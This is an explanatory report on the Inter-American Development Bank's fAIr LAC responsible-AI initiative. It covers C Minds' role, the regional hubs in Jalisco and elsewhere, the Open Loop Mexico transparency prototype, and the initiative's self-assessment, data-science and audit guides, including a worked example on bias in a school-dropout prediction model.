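# C Minds and fAIr LAC, the Inter-American Development Bank's responsible AI initiative

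## What is fAIr LAC, and what did C Minds do in it?

fAIr LAC is an initiative for the responsible use of artificial intelligence (AI) in Latin America and the Caribbean. The Inter-American Development Bank (IDB) started it in 2019, mainly with social services in mind: education, health, social protection, job placement, and matters of gender and diversity. The name hides "AI" inside "fair" and adds the usual abbreviation for the region. In November 2023 the bank presented an expanded phase, fAIr LAC+, according to the Jamaica Observer's *IDB launches expanded platform for responsible AI in LAC* (2023).

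The IDB is a multilateral bank based in Washington that lends to and advises governments in the region. IDB Lab, the IDB Group's innovation laboratory, works with start-ups and runs the entrepreneurship side of fAIr LAC.

C Minds is a much smaller Mexican "action tank" (a think tank that also carries out projects) working on technology, society and the environment. Constanza Gómez Mont founded and heads it. In the World Economic Forum profile *Constanza Gomez-Mont*, she credits its AI lab with a 2018 white paper that spurred the Mexican government to develop a national AI strategy. A second unit, the Eon Resilience Lab, tests draft policies with the organisations that would have to follow them.

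### Why the bank started it

The bank set out its reasoning in a founding technical note from 2020, *Adopción ética y responsable de la inteligencia artificial en América Latina*. In it, Cabrol, González and colleagues describe a region short of nearly everything a government needs to use AI well. Countries had begun to digitise their social services, but the systems were fragmented, and there was often little or no data for poor rural areas. Companies and academics with AI skills existed, but few people in government knew how to make use of them. Cabrol and colleagues also drew on a 2019 index of governments' readiness for AI and found no coherent regional approach to policy and no settled ethical standards. Mexico, Colombia, Uruguay and Argentina were still working out their policies and strategies.

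Part of the motive was economic. Cabrol and colleagues cite an estimate by the consultancy PwC that AI could add 15.7 trillion dollars to the world economy, of which Latin America would capture only 5.4% on current trends. The other part was a fear that AI would increase inequality in what is already the world's most unequal region. Cabrol and colleagues want to avoid a future in which the poor get mass-produced technology and only the rich get personal attention. *The IDB is bringing responsible and ethical AI to Latin America*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, discusses both the economic and inequality concerns.

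Cabrol and colleagues describe several ways a computer system could widen inequality, each needing a different remedy. A model can learn past discrimination from its training data. Their example is Amazon's experimental recruiting tool, which learned from ten years of hiring decisions in a male-dominated industry and went on recommending men. A model can also be trained on too few examples of some groups. Cabrol and colleagues cite a 2018 study of commercial face-analysis services, in which the error rate was 0.8% for white men and 34.7% for dark-skinned women. Better sampling helps with the second problem but may not help with the first, because even a fully representative record of past decisions includes the unfair ones.

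An institution can also cause harm through how it uses a model's output, even when that output shows no bias by the chosen measure. Cabrol and colleagues call this unequal impact. Their example is scores that predict reoffending, which can add to the disadvantages of an already marginalised group even if they meet a formal definition of fairness.

Fairness also has no single formal definition. Demographic parity requires that each group receive the good outcome, such as a scholarship, at the same rate. Equality of opportunity requires that equally qualified people have the same chance, whatever their group. Counterfactual fairness requires that the prediction stay the same if only the protected attribute, such as a person's gender, is changed. These definitions can conflict. If one group has had worse schooling and so has fewer applicants who count as qualified, a rule that treats equally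 qualified applicants alike will generally not award scholarships at equal rates. Cabrol and colleagues leave the choice of definition to the pilots because ideas of justice vary between countries and uses.

Perhaps the most useful thing they ask for is an analysis of "necessity and proportionality" in every case, before any of this mathematics. It should consider whether the social problem calls for an AI system at all, whose rights the system could affect, how many people it could affect, and how vulnerable they are. Even a necessary and well-built system can do harm if the policy attached to it is wrong. A model that predicts which pupils will leave school is of little use to a ministry that has no way to help them.

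### The design: borrowed principles and three dimensions

For its ethics the initiative did not write a new charter. It took over the AI Principles that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich countries, had issued in May 2019. There are five:

- AI should serve inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being.
- It should respect the rule of law, human rights, democratic values and fairness.
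- Those who build and run AI systems should be transparent about them, so that people know when they are dealing with one, can understand its results, and can challenge a result that harms them.
- Systems should be robust and secure throughout their working life.
- The people and organisations behind a system should answer for how it works.

The choice made sense because six countries in the region (Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Mexico and Peru) had already signed up, and the G20 had followed in June 2019. But Cabrol and colleagues acknowledge that signing had changed little in practice, and they asked fAIr LAC to find out what makes such principles hard for agencies to apply. The initiative covers any system that produces information for a decision about social services, whether an official treats the result as advice or the software acts on it directly. It focuses mostly on machine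 learning, in which software finds patterns in data instead of following rules written by people.

The work has three "dimensions". The first is a diverse network of people and institutions. Its most tangible product is an observatory, a public catalogue of AI uses in the region's social services. Cabrol and colleagues wanted the observatory to include projects with no connection to the IDB, so that ministries in different countries could learn from each other.

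The second dimension is capacity for responsible adoption. Its main activity is the pilot, a small trial of an AI system on a social problem. The initiative supports pilots with advice, money and mentors. The bank preferred projects that others could copy, but acknowledged that a model built for one country or city would need to be adapted for the next.

The third is quality and risk mitigation. Its most immediate activity was an ethical self-assessment, a questionnaire that any company could use to look for the main risks in its own system. Cabrol and colleagues acknowledge that companies' incentives may conflict with the general welfare, which weakens this approach. They defend self-regulation as a first step because industry moves faster than government and can try out norms quickly, but they insist that standards and official rules must accompany it. In their scheme, standards need an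 independent technical committee and a third party to certify compliance, while laws need clear consequences for violations. Between standards and laws, they leave room for regulatory experiments, in which companies and officials test a rule before it becomes binding. C Minds later worked on this kind of experiment.

Local alliances called hubs were meant to apply all three dimensions in specific places. By December 2019 there were three hubs, in Uruguay, Costa Rica and the Mexican state of Jalisco.

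### C Minds' part

The strongest evidence that C Minds helped design fAIr LAC comes from the bank itself. Its page for the 2020 IDB report *Artificial Intelligence for Social Good in Latin America and the Caribbean* says that the bank designed fAIr LAC "in collaboration with C Minds" and with input from regional experts. C Minds is the only organisation credited there. The statement is not fully independent, because it comes from the abstract of a report whose first author is Gómez Mont. The founding note refers only to "strategic allies" and does not mention C Minds. Gómez Mont says only that C Minds was helping to develop a regional initiative "by the IDB". These statements support calling C Minds a collaborator in the design, but they do not show which parts of the design were its work.

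The founding note does record that Gómez Mont also sat on the advisory group. Cabrol and colleagues thank 16 members by name, among them the computer scientist Ricardo Baeza-Yates and the digital-rights lawyer Renata Ávila. The group's role was to advise on the initiative's activities and help governments use AI responsibly. It also influenced the note, whose long list of challenges came out of working sessions with specialists and members of the group. Gómez Mont had a say as one of the 16 members, but the bank made the decisions.

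C Minds had a larger role in Jalisco. fAIr LAC describes the hub there as led by the IDB Group, Tecnológico de Monterrey's Guadalajara campus, the state government and C Minds. fAIr LAC's *Who we are* page lists C Minds as an expert, an ally and a Jalisco partner. It lists Google, Microsoft and Telefónica as both donors and experts, so companies that sell AI helped fund the initiative and also advised it.

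It is unclear what, if anything, the IDB paid C Minds. The bank approved an early grant for fAIr LAC in April 2019, worth $0.53 million according to *Fair LAC*, an entry in Early Warning System's database of development-bank projects. The grant was meant to build the bank's own skills in the ethical use of AI, starting with its social-sector department. That September, a second grant of $1.45 million went to Jalisco, with the Mexican side to contribute the same amount. The IDB's project page, *Efficient Social Services for Vulnerable Populations in Jalisco through Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, gives those totals but lists no payment to C Minds. Neither grant should be read as C Minds' budget. Gómez Mont says she has been a consultant to the bank, but gives no dates or sums.

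### The 2020 regional report

C Minds' most visible written contribution is *Artificial Intelligence for Social Good in Latin America and the Caribbean* (Gómez Mont, Del Pozo et al., 2020), which the bank's publication record dates to 30 May 2020. According to its subtitle, the report covers the regional landscape and 12 "country snapshots". Its purpose was to document how governments and others were using AI for the common good and to share that information. It was an early example of the work the observatory was meant to do continuously.

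The report can fairly be treated as largely C Minds' work, though the IDB published it. The bank's record lists four authors (Gómez Mont, Claudia May Del Pozo, Cristina Martínez Pinto and Ana Victoria Martín del Campo Alcocer) without giving their employers, but at least two are from C Minds. Gómez Mont, the lead author, runs it. Martínez Pinto directed its AI for Good Lab, according to Opinno's *How Artificial Intelligence Can Benefit Everyone in Latin America*, where the name appears as Cristina Martinez.

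The founding note's account of national AI strategies is now out of date. In 2020, Cabrol and colleagues named four countries (Mexico, Colombia, Uruguay and Argentina) that were setting AI policies and strategies. Soto, Durán and colleagues (2025) counted nine countries with a national strategy among the 19 covered by the *Latin American Artificial Intelligence Index (ILIA) 2025*. Chile's National Centre for Artificial Intelligence and the United Nations' economic commission for the region produce this index. The comparison is rough because Cabrol and colleagues did not set out to count strategies country by country.

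Only a few of the nine strategies have a budget, an implementation plan or indicators of impact, and Soto and colleagues warn that the rest may remain mere statements. Of the remaining countries, three are drafting a policy and seven have no roadmap, according to the index's website, ILIA's *Latin American Index of Artificial Intelligence 2025* (2025).

The bank's other concerns from 2019 also seem to persist. The region now produces plenty of data, but much of it is unavailable to people who want to build systems with it. The region scores about twice as high on basic AI literacy as on professional training, and four times as high as on advanced specialist talent. IDB Lab's *fAIr Tech Radar*, a later fAIr LAC study, rates the region's maturity in responsible AI at 2.9 on a scale from 1 to 5, with governance and inclusion lagging behind technical progress. These figures suggest that the bank's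 original diagnosis was sound and that the problems were too large for one initiative to solve. They don't measure what fAIr LAC achieved, since nobody knows how the region would have fared without it.

### Open Loop Mexico

In 2021 C Minds and the IDB joined Meta, the owner of Facebook, in testing a set of rules on AI transparency through Open Loop, a global programme that Meta supports. In a report on the programme's work in Asia and the Pacific, Gomes de Andrade (2022) explains that regulators, companies, academics and civil society groups draft a "policy prototype" together and test it before any government enacts it. Testing with a few volunteers can show that a rule that reads well is impossible to follow, before it becomes law for a whole industry.

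The Mexican prototype dealt with transparency and explainability, including in systems that make decisions automatically. Cabrol and colleagues had defined explainability as the ability to understand in human terms how a model works, given its inputs and outputs. The prototype combined a governance framework with a playbook on how to comply. Between February and August 2021, ten Mexican companies that use AI tried it and gave feedback. C Minds took part through its Eon Resilience Lab and the IDB through fAIr LAC. Mexico's National Institute for Transparency, Access to Information and Personal Data Protection (INAI) supported the work. The report came out in August 2023.

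Open Loop's programme page, *AI Transparency & Explainability* (2023), gives sensible but rather general recommendations. Users and other affected people should be able to understand how the system works. Companies should explain their systems briefly and in plain words, including the reasons for a decision and how they handle data. They should put the explanation where customers will see it, in a notification, a message or a picture within the product. A lender, for instance, might show the main reasons for a refusal on the same screen as the decision, where applicants are much more likely to read them than in a privacy policy.

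"Viability" means that the benefits of transparency should outweigh the cost and effort of providing it. The difficulty is who weighs them. A company knows what an explanation costs because its own engineers and lawyers produce it, but much of the benefit goes to others, such as an applicant who learns that a refusal was based on a wrong address. Open Loop names companies as the testers and mentions no customers or applicants among them, and its summary gives no figures for the costs or benefits. The summary also doesn't mention challenging a decision, although the OECD principle that fAIr LAC had adopted includes this.

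Meta's sponsorship deserves the same scrutiny. Meta builds and uses AI on a vast scale and has an interest in what transparency rules require, in Mexico and elsewhere. The exercise still has some value, because only companies can show where a draft rule fails in daily use, and a data-protection authority and a development bank were involved alongside the sponsor. But the ten firms that agreed to take part are a small and probably well-disposed group, and a sponsor can influence a result without touching the data, by choosing which rule to test and which questions to ask. The findings are better evidence of whether companies can work with such rules than of whether the rules protect anyone. Cabrol and colleagues had already argued that self-regulation in general is a place to start and that public rules have to follow.

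In Mexico, the obvious body to take the work further was INAI, which oversaw government transparency and the protection of personal data. INAI was already in difficulty when the report appeared. *Governance or simulation?* (2025), an opinion article by a Mexican philosopher in Latinoamérica21, recounts how conflicts over the appointment of commissioners stalled its open-government work in 2023. In November 2024 the Senate passed a reform that abolished INAI and six other autonomous bodies, and in January 2025 the federal government launched an Agency for Digital Transformation and Telecommunications. One of the agency's directorates can draft legal initiatives, so a prototype could still, in principle, lead to a law. However, the agency did not exist when the ten companies ran their tests, and it is part of the federal government, whereas INAI was autonomous.

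The need remains. In *Transparencia Algorítmica* (2025), the Mexican digital-rights group R3D describes predictive systems in the federal and other public administrations as still incipient, but warns that recent reforms open the way to them, based on mass data collection and without adequate transparency or accountability. The state of Jalisco has gone further on paper. Its AI policy of July 2024, quoted in a document from gLOCAL Evaluation Week (2026), requires the state's AI systems to be transparent or explainable, with a comprehensible account of how they work and an honest account of their limits. Open Loop dealt with the same subject, and C Minds had been active in the state for years, but the quoted passage does not indicate that the policy drew on the prototype.

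## How were the regional hubs organised, and what became of them?

The bank worked through hubs because AI projects depend heavily on local conditions. Someone nearby has to obtain the data, gain the ministry's support and find people who can build or adapt the system. fAIr LAC describes the hubs as places that have favourable conditions for this work and should become local benchmarks for the responsible use of AI.

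The bank also wanted lessons to pass both ways between the hubs and the wider region. A hub could draw on the region's shared principles, tools and advisers, and fAIr LAC's *Pilots* explains that the bank and its partners would record what they learned from the pilots for use elsewhere in the region. Working together might also keep countries from writing conflicting AI rules. This was still a concern in 2024, when *Responsible Artificial Intelligence for Growth in Latin America and the Caribbean*, a funding proposal by Carrasco, Narita and colleagues for a later IDB Lab programme, listed differences between national rules as a risk because they make it hard to offer the same services everywhere.

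Colombia became the fourth hub, after the three from 2019. A university managed the work in Jalisco, while an investment-promotion agency led the hub in Costa Rica, a government agency the one in Uruguay, and a technology-policy centre the one in Colombia.

### Jalisco: who paid and who did what

In November 2019, two months after the bank approved the Jalisco grant, the private university Tecnológico de Monterrey (Tec) opened an AI Hub on its Guadalajara campus. IBM and Intel were among its company partners, and its first project was fAIr Jalisco. Tec's AI Hub, a unit of the university with its own research, consulting and teaching, is separate from the fAIr LAC hub, the four-party alliance to which Tec belongs.

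González (2019), writing for the university's news service, reports that Tec was to contribute $1 million and the state $450,000, together half of the planned $2.9 million budget. But Tec de Monterrey's *Con Inteligencia Artificial*, an article on the start of the work, puts the investment at $2.45 million, which is lower by exactly the state's planned share. Enrique Cortés, the director of Tec's AI Hub, later said in Tec de Monterrey's *¡A incubar con Inteligencia Artificial! El Tec apoya a emprendedores* that Tec and the bank were funding the initiative and that the state was its beneficiary. The state may therefore never have paid its $450,000, or the university may instead have left out a state contribution in staff time or data. Tec's $1 million came largely as professors' research time, laboratories and software.

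Tec was the bank's "executing agency". In that role, according to a profile of the hub's start-up programme hosted by The Global Health Network, Tec received the bank's money, added its own and was responsible for planning and carrying out the work. The bank tracked progress, audited the accounts and gave expert advice. The state government supplied the social problems to work on and, as González reports, was to open its data to the people working on them.

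The plan ran for three years and had three linked components, each led by a different school of the university. Tec's School of Humanities and Social Sciences worked with C Minds on alliances and training. The School of Engineering and Sciences developed AI systems for the state. The business school supported start-ups through its entrepreneurship institute. More than 40 Tec researchers took part.

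The problems the hub was meant to address changed over time. At the launch, the state wanted predictive models for diabetic retinopathy (eye damage caused by diabetes), for keeping students in school and for preventing juvenile delinquency. Traffic was soon added. When the hub invited start-ups to apply, the state's priorities were health, education, the environment and the digital transformation of government. The pilots that fAIr LAC attributes to Jalisco include one on retinopathy and another on gender-based violence.

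### C Minds' share of the work

C Minds' one clearly documented task was in the alliances and training component, where it and the humanities school were to develop technical and ethical knowledge about AI and then pass it on. This fits Cortés's description of C Minds as a consultancy with expertise in public policy. Opinno also describes a joint effort by public bodies, universities and other organisations to promote policies on using AI against school dropout and for young people in conflict with the law. Those were two of Jalisco's first three problem areas, and Martínez Pinto was then working on federal and local AI policy for C Minds.

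The component's most concrete published result is the number of officials trained. Ernesto Stein, the IDB Group's representative in Mexico, said in 2023 that the programme had trained more than 300 public officials in the basic concepts of AI and its responsible use, according to Tec de Monterrey's *Apoyo a startups, clave para la inteligencia artificial*. Stein credited the programme as a whole, so C Minds' share of the teaching is unknown. It is also unclear from the figure whether any agency later bought or ran its systems differently.

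Tec's engineers were responsible for building the models, and its business school was responsible for supporting the start-ups. C Minds may have advised on either task, but there is no good reason to credit it with the results.

### PASIA and the public events

The start-up component is the best documented. It centred on PASIA, the Artificial Intelligence Startups Acceleration Program. Twenty start-ups responded to the first call in late 2020, and the organisers chose eight for a year of intensive training in 2021. The training covered engineering and business, a combination Cortés considered rare anywhere and unique in Latin America. The plan was to train 24 companies in three groups.

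The second group had 12 start-ups and a shorter programme of six months' support from the entrepreneurship institute. It ended with a "Demo Day" in 2022, where each company had three minutes to present to an audience that included investors. A third group followed, which included Warmi, a women's health company. By the 2023 forum, Cortés put the total at 24, the number planned. If the earlier counts are right, the third group had only four companies.

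Tec de Monterrey's *6 startups con inteligencia artificial presentados en programa del Tec* describes half of the second group, a mixed selection for a programme about social problems. Talov made phone apps for people with visual or hearing disabilities, and Amanda Care ran a WhatsApp assistant for patients with chronic illnesses. The other four offered realistic digital humans for animation and visual effects, an assistant for insurance agents, a service that diagnosed small firms' finances, and a virtual interviewer for credit decisions. The rules allowed this mix because fAIr LAC considered work on the state's priority areas desirable but did not require it.

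The virtual interviewer, Nauphilius, analyses applicants' facial micro-expressions to judge whether their answers are true. Its stated purpose is to help people and small firms that lack credit. If Nauphilius had the kind of bias that the bank's founding note described in other face-analysis software, a lender relying on it could refuse honest applicants because the software misread their faces. A Tec specialist said that the start-ups were seeking to apply AI ethically. But Tec de Monterrey mentions only business and technology experts among the people who assessed the start-ups that applied, and describes no ethical test of the products. The companies may have gone through one during the programme, but it is strange not to mention it when the hub's purpose was responsible AI.

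PASIA's organisers published the number of companies they had supported, but it is hard to tell from that how much the programme achieved. It would be more useful to know how many of the companies survived, raised money or served people who had gone without a service. Cortés recalled that Mexico's well-funded AI start-ups could be counted on one's hands in 2020, and described a boom by 2023. The programme may have contributed to the boom, but so may ChatGPT, which came out in November 2022 and which Cortés credited with setting off a surge of public interest in AI.

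The hub's other events were aimed at a wider public. It held free monthly "AI Talks" for people with no prior knowledge, on subjects such as politics, job hunting and violence against women. One organiser called this "evangelising", according to Tec de Monterrey. It also held hackathons, and workshops where established companies showed entrepreneurs how to use AI tools. fAIr LAC describes these activities but gives no attendance figures. The hub and Tec also organised a forum called InventIA. At its third edition, in 2023, the partners presented the results of three years' work and began drafting a Jalisco manifesto on AI.

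The IDB now marks the Jalisco project as closed. Its project page lists progress reports for periods up to December 2023, so the project remained open for about four years. The page lists no closing report, so outsiders cannot compare the results with the original targets or see how the partners divided the money.

### Costa Rica, Uruguay and Colombia

In Costa Rica, the hub was led by CINDE, the country's investment-promotion agency, which set up an advisory council that met monthly and produced strategic guidelines. The council brought together the science and education ministries, the social security fund, the national register of people receiving state benefits, the business school INCAE, and companies including Intel and Microsoft. This membership was well suited to social services because it included the bodies that held the data and ran the programmes. However, CINDE's job is to attract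 investment, and Microsoft was also a donor to fAIr LAC. Neither fact shows that the advice was biased, but a council like this needs members willing to argue against adopting a system.

The bank backed the Costa Rican work with a grant for a roadmap towards a national framework for responsible AI. Early Warning System's *Support for the guiding framework for the responsible and ethical use* puts the grant at about $100,000, less than a tenth of what the bank gave Jalisco. The bank approved it in April 2021 and has since closed it, according to the IDB's project page of the same name. The title of an IDB procurement notice, *Construcción del diagnóstico y la identificación de prioridades para la Estrategia Nacional*, indicates that the work included a contract to assess the country's situation and identify priorities for a national AI strategy.

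AGESIC, the government's digital agency, led the Uruguay hub, whose main product was a strategy for using AI in public administration. Carrasco and colleagues report that the government put the strategy out for public consultation, analysed and answered the contributions, and included some of them in the final text. AGESIC could write the approach into the state's own plans, which was a more direct route into government than Jalisco's, where a university could train officials and show them a prototype.

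The Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution led fAIr LAC's work in Colombia, which concentrated on public policy and on digital projects in agencies that use AI. Carrasco and colleagues credit fAIr LAC with developing both a national policy for digital transformation and AI and an ethical framework for AI. This probably overstates the bank's role, because it funded the work from a small regional grant of April 2019 that also had to cover Uruguay. More likely, fAIr LAC advised on policies that Colombia's government was already preparing.

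C Minds has no documented role in running these three hubs. fAIr LAC lists it as a partner only in Jalisco, and it is not among the members of Costa Rica's council. Carrasco and colleagues do not mention it in their account of the work in the three countries. C Minds may have given advice there as a member of the wider network, but that would not give it a role in a hub.

### From hubs to tools for companies

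When the bank presented fAIr LAC+ in November 2023, it promised a "one-stop-shop" with advice, training and tools. The new phase would help governments write rules, adopt technology and build skills. It would also support pilots and "sandboxes", controlled settings where officials can test a rule or technology before using it widely. The bank also promised a network of centres of excellence in AI research, but its announcement (IDB, 2023) does not mention the hubs.

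The closest thing to a public evaluation of the earlier years is a list of lessons in the 2024 proposal by Carrasco and colleagues, drawn from pilots in Mexico, Chile, Colombia and Costa Rica. Most are general advice to proceed gradually, keep training people, and discuss AI in simple language with everyone involved. A more revealing lesson is that projects need the commitment of both an organisation's leaders and its technical staff, to make it more likely that pilots "will be executed and monitored", which suggests that some pilots had trouble getting that far. Another is that teams should track ethical questions in the same management tools as the rest of the project, presumably so that nobody treats them as a separate exercise.

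The proposal was for RAI 4 Growth ("Responsible AI for Growth"), which IDB Lab runs with Adigital, a Spanish association of more than 500 digital companies. IDB Lab provides $1.7 million of the three-year budget of $3.2 million. The programme began with five countries: Chile, Colombia, Ecuador, Mexico and Uruguay. Three of them had hubs, but Costa Rica was not among the five.

RAI 4 Growth has a different focus from the hubs. It offers training, risk assessments and certificates to start-ups, small businesses and investors, and aims to have 250 AI developers and 1,000 smaller companies using its tools. It also aims for participating companies' products to reach 3,000 vulnerable people, a very modest number for an initiative that began with social services for the poor. It wants 350,000 women to use or benefit from products whose makers have taken steps against gender bias. Carrasco and colleagues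 openly acknowledge the risk of "ethics washing", in which companies join to improve their reputation, and propose outside checks before any company gets a certificate.

Adigital had no experience in the region, so the plan was to rely on the contacts that IDB Lab and fAIr LAC had built. The first cooperation agreements were to be with organisations that already had a relationship with fAIr LAC. That could give former hub partners a new role, but the proposal does not name C Minds or reserve a place for the hubs.

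The programme itself is active. The IDB's project page for RAI 4 Growth lists a September 2025 progress report and April 2026 procurement documents for a technical update of fAIr LAC's self-assessment tool for start-ups. IDB Lab's recent article *From Building AI to Controlling It* presents fAIr LAC mainly as a set of tools for companies and investors and does not mention hubs.

There is no comparable sign from 2025 or 2026 that the four hubs still operate as alliances. fAIr LAC's website describes them in the present tense, but the pages are undated. In Jalisco, Tec de Monterrey's AI Hub has continued to work with start-ups. The university describes the AI Hub's part in Jeei, a platform that uses AI to assess young companies and direct them to funds and services in the state. This is evidence that the university's unit survived, but not that the alliance did.

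There is no dated evidence that C Minds still takes part in fAIr LAC. It has since worked with IDB Lab on other projects, such as NaturaTech LAC.

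## What do the guides and tools ask a public agency to do?

fAIr LAC collected its practical guidance in a package called "fAIr LAC in a box". It contains an ethical self-assessment for the public sector, a project formulation manual, a data science manual, an algorithmic audit guide and a separate self-assessment for start-ups. An agency could use the four public-sector tools in that order during a single project, starting before it has any software and finishing after the system is in use.

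### The risks behind the questions

Many of the questions in the package follow from the list of challenges in the bank's founding note. Some concern the choice of project and the data, such as whether the problem calls for AI, whether past decisions were discriminatory, and whether the data include enough examples of each group. Others arise while a team builds and runs the system.

Information leakage makes a model look better than it is. One cause is testing a model on the data used to train it, which Cabrol and colleagues compare to an exam for which the student already has the answers. A subtler cause is training a model on facts that nobody would have at the time of prediction. If a model learned to predict dropouts from records of cancelled school meals, it might only be detecting pupils who had already left.

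A model can also get worse without anyone modifying it, because the world changes and the patterns it learned no longer hold. Cabrol and colleagues want a named team to keep checking whether the model's assumptions are still valid.

Accountability is partly a legal problem. If an algorithm sets the order in which an emergency department sees patients and one dies waiting, it may be unclear who is responsible, especially if the hospital rents the software from a company. Leaving the final decision to a person does not fully solve this. Cabrol and colleagues cite research by Nesta, a British innovation foundation, which found that some officials ignore such tools, while others combine the results with their own, often biased, common sense.

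### From an idea to a working model

The public-sector self-assessment is a questionnaire for finding "red flags", or signs of the most serious ethical risks in an AI system. It gives the team an early list of things to investigate. But people can only report the problems they know about, so a team that has never compared its model's errors in different groups may honestly report no red flags.

Hermosilla's project formulation manual, *Responsible use of AI for public policy*, is for officials who plan an AI project and later lead it. The manual, which the audit guide's references date to 2021, covers planning, design, execution and monitoring. It comes with a checklist, a template for a feasibility workshop, a worksheet on design and feasibility, and recommendations for the project director. An agency that fills in the forms has a written case for the project before it pays anyone to build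 a model.

The data science manual, *Uso responsável da IA para as políticas públicas* (González, Ortiz and Sánchez Ávalos, 2020), is much more technical. It is for teams with basic statistics and programming, and includes worked examples with computer code. The IDB and the OECD produced the manual. It doesn't name C Minds as a partner, but the authors thank Gómez Mont and nine other people for support and comments. The audit guide's acknowledgements don't mention her or C Minds.

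The manual's main tool is fAIr LAC's *Robust and Responsible AI Checklist* (2022), which the technical team should review continuously with the official who will make the decisions. These are some of its questions and checks, in shortened form:

- **Planning:** Could another solution work without personal data or automated decisions? Which groups need protection? What will the agency do with the model's results?
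- **Data:** How do the people in the database differ from the population the system will serve? Why are some observations missing?
- **Model:** Do the test data cover the protected groups? What would each kind of error mean for the people affected?
- **Use:** Is there a plan to monitor performance over time, including in each group?
- **Accountability:** Can the agency explain to an individual why it made a particular decision?

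Some of the advice is about predicting rare outcomes. If 5 pupils in 100 leave school, a model that predicts that nobody will leave is right 95% of the time but useless, because it misses all 5. fAIr LAC therefore recommends that models give probabilities instead of a yes or no, and that teams choose a cut-off by studying the errors instead of accepting the usual 50%. When there are very few examples of the outcome, the team may need to collect more.

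To prevent leakage, the team must keep the test data separate even while cleaning the training data and selecting variables. The Spanish version, fAIr LAC's *Lista de verificación de IA robusta y responsable* (2022), adds that a test should reproduce the time periods of real use and, where relevant, include groups that were not in the training data. For example, a model that will be used in new schools needs to be tested on schools it was not trained on.

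Perhaps the most demanding suggestion is to keep some cases, chosen at random where possible, under the existing procedure and compare them with cases handled using the model. This would show whether using the model helps people in practice, taking into account that some officials may ignore its advice. A test on old records can only show whether the model's predictions were accurate.

The team also completes a data profile and a model card. The data profile, fAIr LAC's *Perfil de datos* (2022), records who created the data, why and how, and whether the collection complied with data-protection rules. The model card describes the system, its assumptions and the steps taken to reduce risk. A later team or an auditor can use these documents to work out what the original developers did.

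González and colleagues don't set a maximum error rate for all systems, because the acceptable rate depends on the use. They argue that people who understand a system's limits can use it responsibly even if it is rather inaccurate, and that excellent scores don't prevent irresponsible use by people who don't understand those limits.

### A worked example: pupils at risk of leaving school

In an invented example, an education ministry has a model to identify pupils at risk of dropping out. The team tests it on records from a past year that were not used to train it. The model flags 89 of the 110 pupils who dropped out that year.

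| | Pupils who left | Found by the model | Missed | Share found |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Towns | 90 | 81 | 9 | 90% |
| Rural areas | 20 | 8 | 12 | 40% |
| Total | 110 | 89 | 21 | 81% |

The overall rate of 81% looks good because most of the pupils who left were in towns. Rural pupils are only 18% of those who left, but 57% of those the model missed.

The data science checklist should catch this before launch, since it includes a check for different error rates in protected groups. But the check only works if the team has identified rural pupils as a protected group. The checklist's examples of protected attributes include age, gender, race and level of marginalisation, so a team could easily compare boys with girls but not rural pupils with urban ones. An audit might find the problem later, after the model had overlooked many rural pupils.

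The team should then ask how certain the gap is. The 40% is a rough estimate because it comes from only 20 rural pupils, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 22% to 61%. The interval for the towns is about 82% to 95%. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference, though the gap's exact size is uncertain.

The team then looks for the cause. Rural schools may record absences late, or the data may omit a factor that matters in the countryside, such as distance to school. In either case, better data would help more than a more sophisticated algorithm. If the training data includes too few rural dropouts, the team can collect more cases or give the existing ones more weight.

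The ministry could also use a lower cut-off for rural pupils, a method that fAIr LAC suggests for achieving equality of opportunity. To match the towns' 90%, the model would have to find 18 of the 20. A lower cut-off would also produce more false alarms. A false alarm that leads to free tutoring wastes some money, but one that makes teachers expect less of a pupil does harm. And if the model can hardly tell rural pupils apart, a low enough cut-off will flag nearly all of them. The ministry would do better to rely on rural teachers until it has a model that works for rural pupils.

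After any change, the team needs a new test on different pupils. Choosing a cut-off because it works well on these 20 and then reporting its result on the same 20 would be another case of information leakage.

### The audit guide

An algorithmic audit examines a system's data, design and effects, usually once the system is in operation. *Algorithmic Audit for Decision-Making or Decision Support Systems* (Aránguiz Villagrán, 2022) is for policymakers and project leaders. Aránguiz Villagrán is a professor at the Pontificia Universidad Católica de Chile, and AGESIC, the Uruguayan agency that led the country's hub, reviewed the text.

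He recommends a small pilot, for example in one city rather than a whole region, with an audit at the end and more at intervals afterward. The first audit should wait until the system's real effects are visible, but not so long that the auditor can do nothing for the people already harmed. The auditor may be an agency employee but must not have helped develop the system.

How much care a system needs depends on its importance and on the risk of error. To assess that risk, Aránguiz Villagrán considers how often errors happen, how badly they affect people, and whether they fall more heavily on some groups. In the invented example, the ministry might accept the overall error rate but still reject the system because some groups bear more of the errors. He says that not using a system must remain an option.

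The audit has six stages. The auditors define its scope, identify and interview the people involved, collect documents, test the system, analyse the results, and follow up. They should ask, among other things, how the agency stops people from using the system for anything other than its original purpose. At the end, the agency has an audit report, a table of risks and a plan for reducing them. It must then decide whether to keep, change or withdraw the system.

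Aránguiz Villagrán prefers yes-or-no judgements because graded ones can leave grey areas. Such judgements are hard to combine with the data science manual's approach, in which the acceptable error depends on the context. An auditor cannot mark a 40% rural detection rate as compliant or non-compliant unless someone has set a minimum. The agency should set that minimum before seeing the results, or it will be tempted to choose one that the system already meets.

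His most practical advice is that an agency buying a system should use the contract to secure the right to unlimited audits and require access to the source code and technical documents. Without such clauses, the supplier can refuse audits or access when problems appear, and the agency may have to either trust the company or abandon a system it has paid for.

### The self-assessment for start-ups

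IDB Lab's self-assessment is for AI suppliers. According to IDB's *Ethical Assessment of AI for Actors within the Entrepreneurial Ecosystem* (2021), it covers design, governance and security, human involvement, data and algorithms, the people concerned, and communication. The questions depend on which of three stages the business has reached, from an early idea to an established small company. The entrepreneur gets a list of weaknesses and possible improvements.

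IDB Lab intended the tool for funders and accelerators too, so that entrepreneurs would not bear the duty alone. This is sensible because a young company has little time for ethical questions that no investor or customer asks. A public agency could ask bidders for their completed assessments, but it would still need to check the answers.

### The Laura audit

The fullest published example of an audit under fAIr LAC is the audit of Laura, a Brazilian system that warns hospital staff when a patient's condition may be getting worse. The system is named after a baby who died of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, after 18 days in intensive care in Curitiba, according to fAIr LAC's *LAURA*.

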